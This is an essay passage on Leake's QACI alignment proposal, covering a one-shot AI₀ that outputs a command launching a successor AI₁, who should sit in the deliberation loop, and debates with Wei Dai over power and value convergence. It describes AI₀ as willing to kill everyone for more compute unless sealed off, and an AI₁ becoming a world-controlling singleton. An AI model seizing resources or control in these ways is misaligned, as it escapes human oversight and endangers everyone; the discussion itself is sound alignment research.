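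Leake's limit on hell could survive as a meta-value, since it resembles the example about suffering. The ban on children looks more like a provisional answer that later rounds might revise. But the procedure will not always be easy to separate from the outcome. If the person in the loop decides that everyone should have an equal say, someone who makes a thousand copies of themselves might get a thousand votes. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), an essay about how to treat beings with different values, raised a similar problem for an AI that respects everyone's boundaries, because somebody could mass-produce the simplest being that qualifies. The person in the loop would have to decide who counts before leaving the other decisions to everyone.

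They would also have to care about people who can do nothing for them, as altruism in Leake's sense requires. A commenter called Morphism suggested that someone who wants only their own happiness could still end up working for everyone's if they reason as though they could have turned out to be anyone. Leake agreed that this reasoning was probably correct but would not call it intrinsically altruistic. The distinction matters a great deal in the loop because the person there has no need to bargain with anybody, so someone who was kind only to get something back would have no reason to continue. Someone who reasoned as Morphism described might stay kind for longer, but only if they kept ignoring that they had turned out to be the one in charge.

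### What is left for utopian writing to do

Under Leake's plan, nobody has to describe utopia before building the AI. Orthogonal works backwards from a plausible story of how the world survives AI, but that story doesn't have to cover daily life afterwards. The dialogue about QACI includes no step of giving the AI utopian fiction. The AI might receive a copy of Wikipedia, but only to help it identify which possible world is ours.

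The reader of *everything is okay* who hoped personal utopias might help a future AI may or may not have been repeating Leake's view. The reader's other reason, that people can give each other new ideas about what to enjoy, fits QACI better. Someone who had read and argued about many utopias would start the week with more possibilities in mind. Leake's exchange with readers worked a little like this, since the idea of the merged mind came up only after a question about families.

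An aligned AI that wanted to know what Leake in particular enjoys could simply ask them.

### One command and a successor

Leake calls the AI that receives the goal AI₀. It is not yet anything like Elua, and it would act only once, returning a single output, perhaps a command for a Linux computer, and then halting. Leake expects the command to build and launch a better AI, called AI₁, which would look after the world from then on. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* explains that a single decision can be enough because the AI can decide to run again with different inputs.

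AI₀ would be dangerous because it would optimize only the score of its output. Leake writes that it would kill everyone to get more computing power if it could. The builders would have to seal it off so well that the command was its only useful influence on the world. Any concern for people would have to come from the scores. Someone who had thought about it properly should give a low score to a command that launched a careless AI₁.

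This makes the person's job much bigger than describing a good world, because they have to judge a program that may run the universe. The rough sketch would also leave them to pick a decision theory (a set of principles for choosing actions) and work out how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, so they could get the ethics right and still launch the wrong program.

Leake considers a singleton the most likely outcome and expects a well-designed AI₁ to become that singleton. The critic who expected AI to drift towards conditions that suit machines reasoned that computer hardware works across a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies can survive. Over time, the critic argued, whatever helps the machines persist would prevail, even if nobody intended it. The critic also held that controlling an AI always requires a feedback loop to detect and correct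 errors.

Leake answered that AI₀ has no such loop because it acts only once. An aligned singleton's deliberate decisions, rather than selection, would then determine conditions on Earth. This is a strong reply to the worry about competition, because selection requires variants that spread at different rates, and a singleton could stop them from spreading.

It is less convincing about mistakes within AI₁, which would have to learn and act for an extremely long time and so would need feedback after all. The error correction Leake has in mind restores a damaged copy to match the original, which does not help if the original had a slightly wrong idea of suffering.

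Outsiders cannot easily check this part of the plan, because Leake publishes little about how to build such an AI. The dialogue describes work on a continuously acting version as possibly too dangerous to publish, and Leake has unlisted some posts for similar reasons.

### Whose thinking counts

In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai argued against handing parts of the universe to AIs with different values too soon, because our descendants might discover what is right after millions of years of moral philosophy and find that they had already given most of the universe away. Carlsmith replied that an AI's programmers could use the same argument to leave out the rest of humanity. They could say that if sharing power is right, they will discover this through their own reflection and can share it later. QACI with a single user comes close to that arrangement.

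Leake thinks the user does not have to solve morality alone, because they can defer to other people from inside the process. Dai doubted that the user would still want to, since many seemingly idealistic people in history have refused to give up power once they had it. Dai added that anyone sure they would defer later might as well do it beforehand. Dai also pointed out that individuals and small groups have a poor record of solving morality by themselves, and that humanity as a whole is arguably the only group known to make lasting progress in philosophy.

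Leake wondered how many of those idealists had only been pretending. A sincere person who feared corruption could use the process to design a better process, which would be more likely to keep or recover the values they had just before launch. Leake stressed that only one suitable person or group is needed, and thought there were plausibly a few at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. This reduces the problem of what an AI should want to finding someone smart and reasonable whose goals will stay stable, which Leake considers a much smaller problem.

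The loop offers some protection against the effects of power, because the person in it is never more than a week away from their old life, whereas a dictator may have had thirty years of flattery. But power could still affect them quickly if they knew that their notes would decide the future of the universe. They would also have to stay sane after realising that they might exist only in an AI's calculation. Leake thinks some people understand the situation well enough to manage this, but requiring it limits the choice to people who probably think rather alike.

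Dai asked how anyone could know that a candidate's reflection would not go wrong, or that their real values were altruistic. Dai also asked how to persuade people who distrusted the candidate from the start. Leake did not answer these questions in the thread. The problem is practical as well as moral, since Dai expected programmers who refused to share power to provoke a lot of conflict.

A larger group would help, and Leake's original proposal allowed for several people who could communicate during their intervals. Somebody would still have to choose the group and its working conditions, and could choose badly. Dai suggested, for example, that past moral progress may have depended on competition or status-seeking, and that a completely safe place with no deadline might sap the group's motivation.

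### Whether different people would agree

The choice of person matters less if careful thought would lead almost everyone to the same values. In another discussion of QACI, a critic brought up Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who promoted altruism and went to prison for fraud. They may have had the right values and made terrible mistakes, or never had those values at all. A supporter of QACI was 60% confident that these two and almost everyone else would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough, and would be fairly comfortable with an AI that maximised Bankman-Fried's CEV.

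The critic was not comfortable with maximising their own values. They thought a person living in a normal society might have different values from the same person with control of the universe. They wanted people to design a social process that most of them could justifiably trust, and then point the AI at that process. The supporter conceded that it would be a huge problem if values failed to converge, and that the only sure way around it was to be the person whose values the AI extrapolates, which only one person can be.

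Even one person's reflection might not settle on one answer, because small differences in the order of their thoughts could lead to different conclusions. Critics raised this objection against CEV long before QACI. Leake's mathematics allows for this possibility by producing a range of possible answers with different weights. In the simplest version, the AI averages their scores.

Suppose, as an invented example, that answers with 60% of the weight score plan A at 0.6 and plan B at 0.5, while the other 40% score A at 0 and B at 0.5. Plan A averages 0.36 and plan B 0.5, so B wins even though most of the weight favoured A. That result seems right if the minority had good reason to find A horrifying, but averaging also gives more influence to answers that use extreme scores.

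Leake suggests replacing the simple average with a bargaining method called Rose, which is supposed to resist threats. They also list other options for further work, such as treating extreme scores as less probable or giving each answer a limited number of votes to distribute. The builders would have to choose among these methods before the AI ran. That choice could determine the outcome if the person's reflection ended in disagreement about children or hell.

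Other people would rather keep the reflection in the real world. One reader of the dialogue preferred an AI just capable enough to end the immediate danger, leaving the remaining problems to humans. Dai would stop AI development, use voluntary embryo selection to raise human intelligence for a few generations, and let those people decide. Unlike the person in the loop, they would have time to raise children and learn from their mistakes. Leake doubts they would have that long before AI or competition took away the chance. Dai does not think dangers other than AI are moving very quickly.
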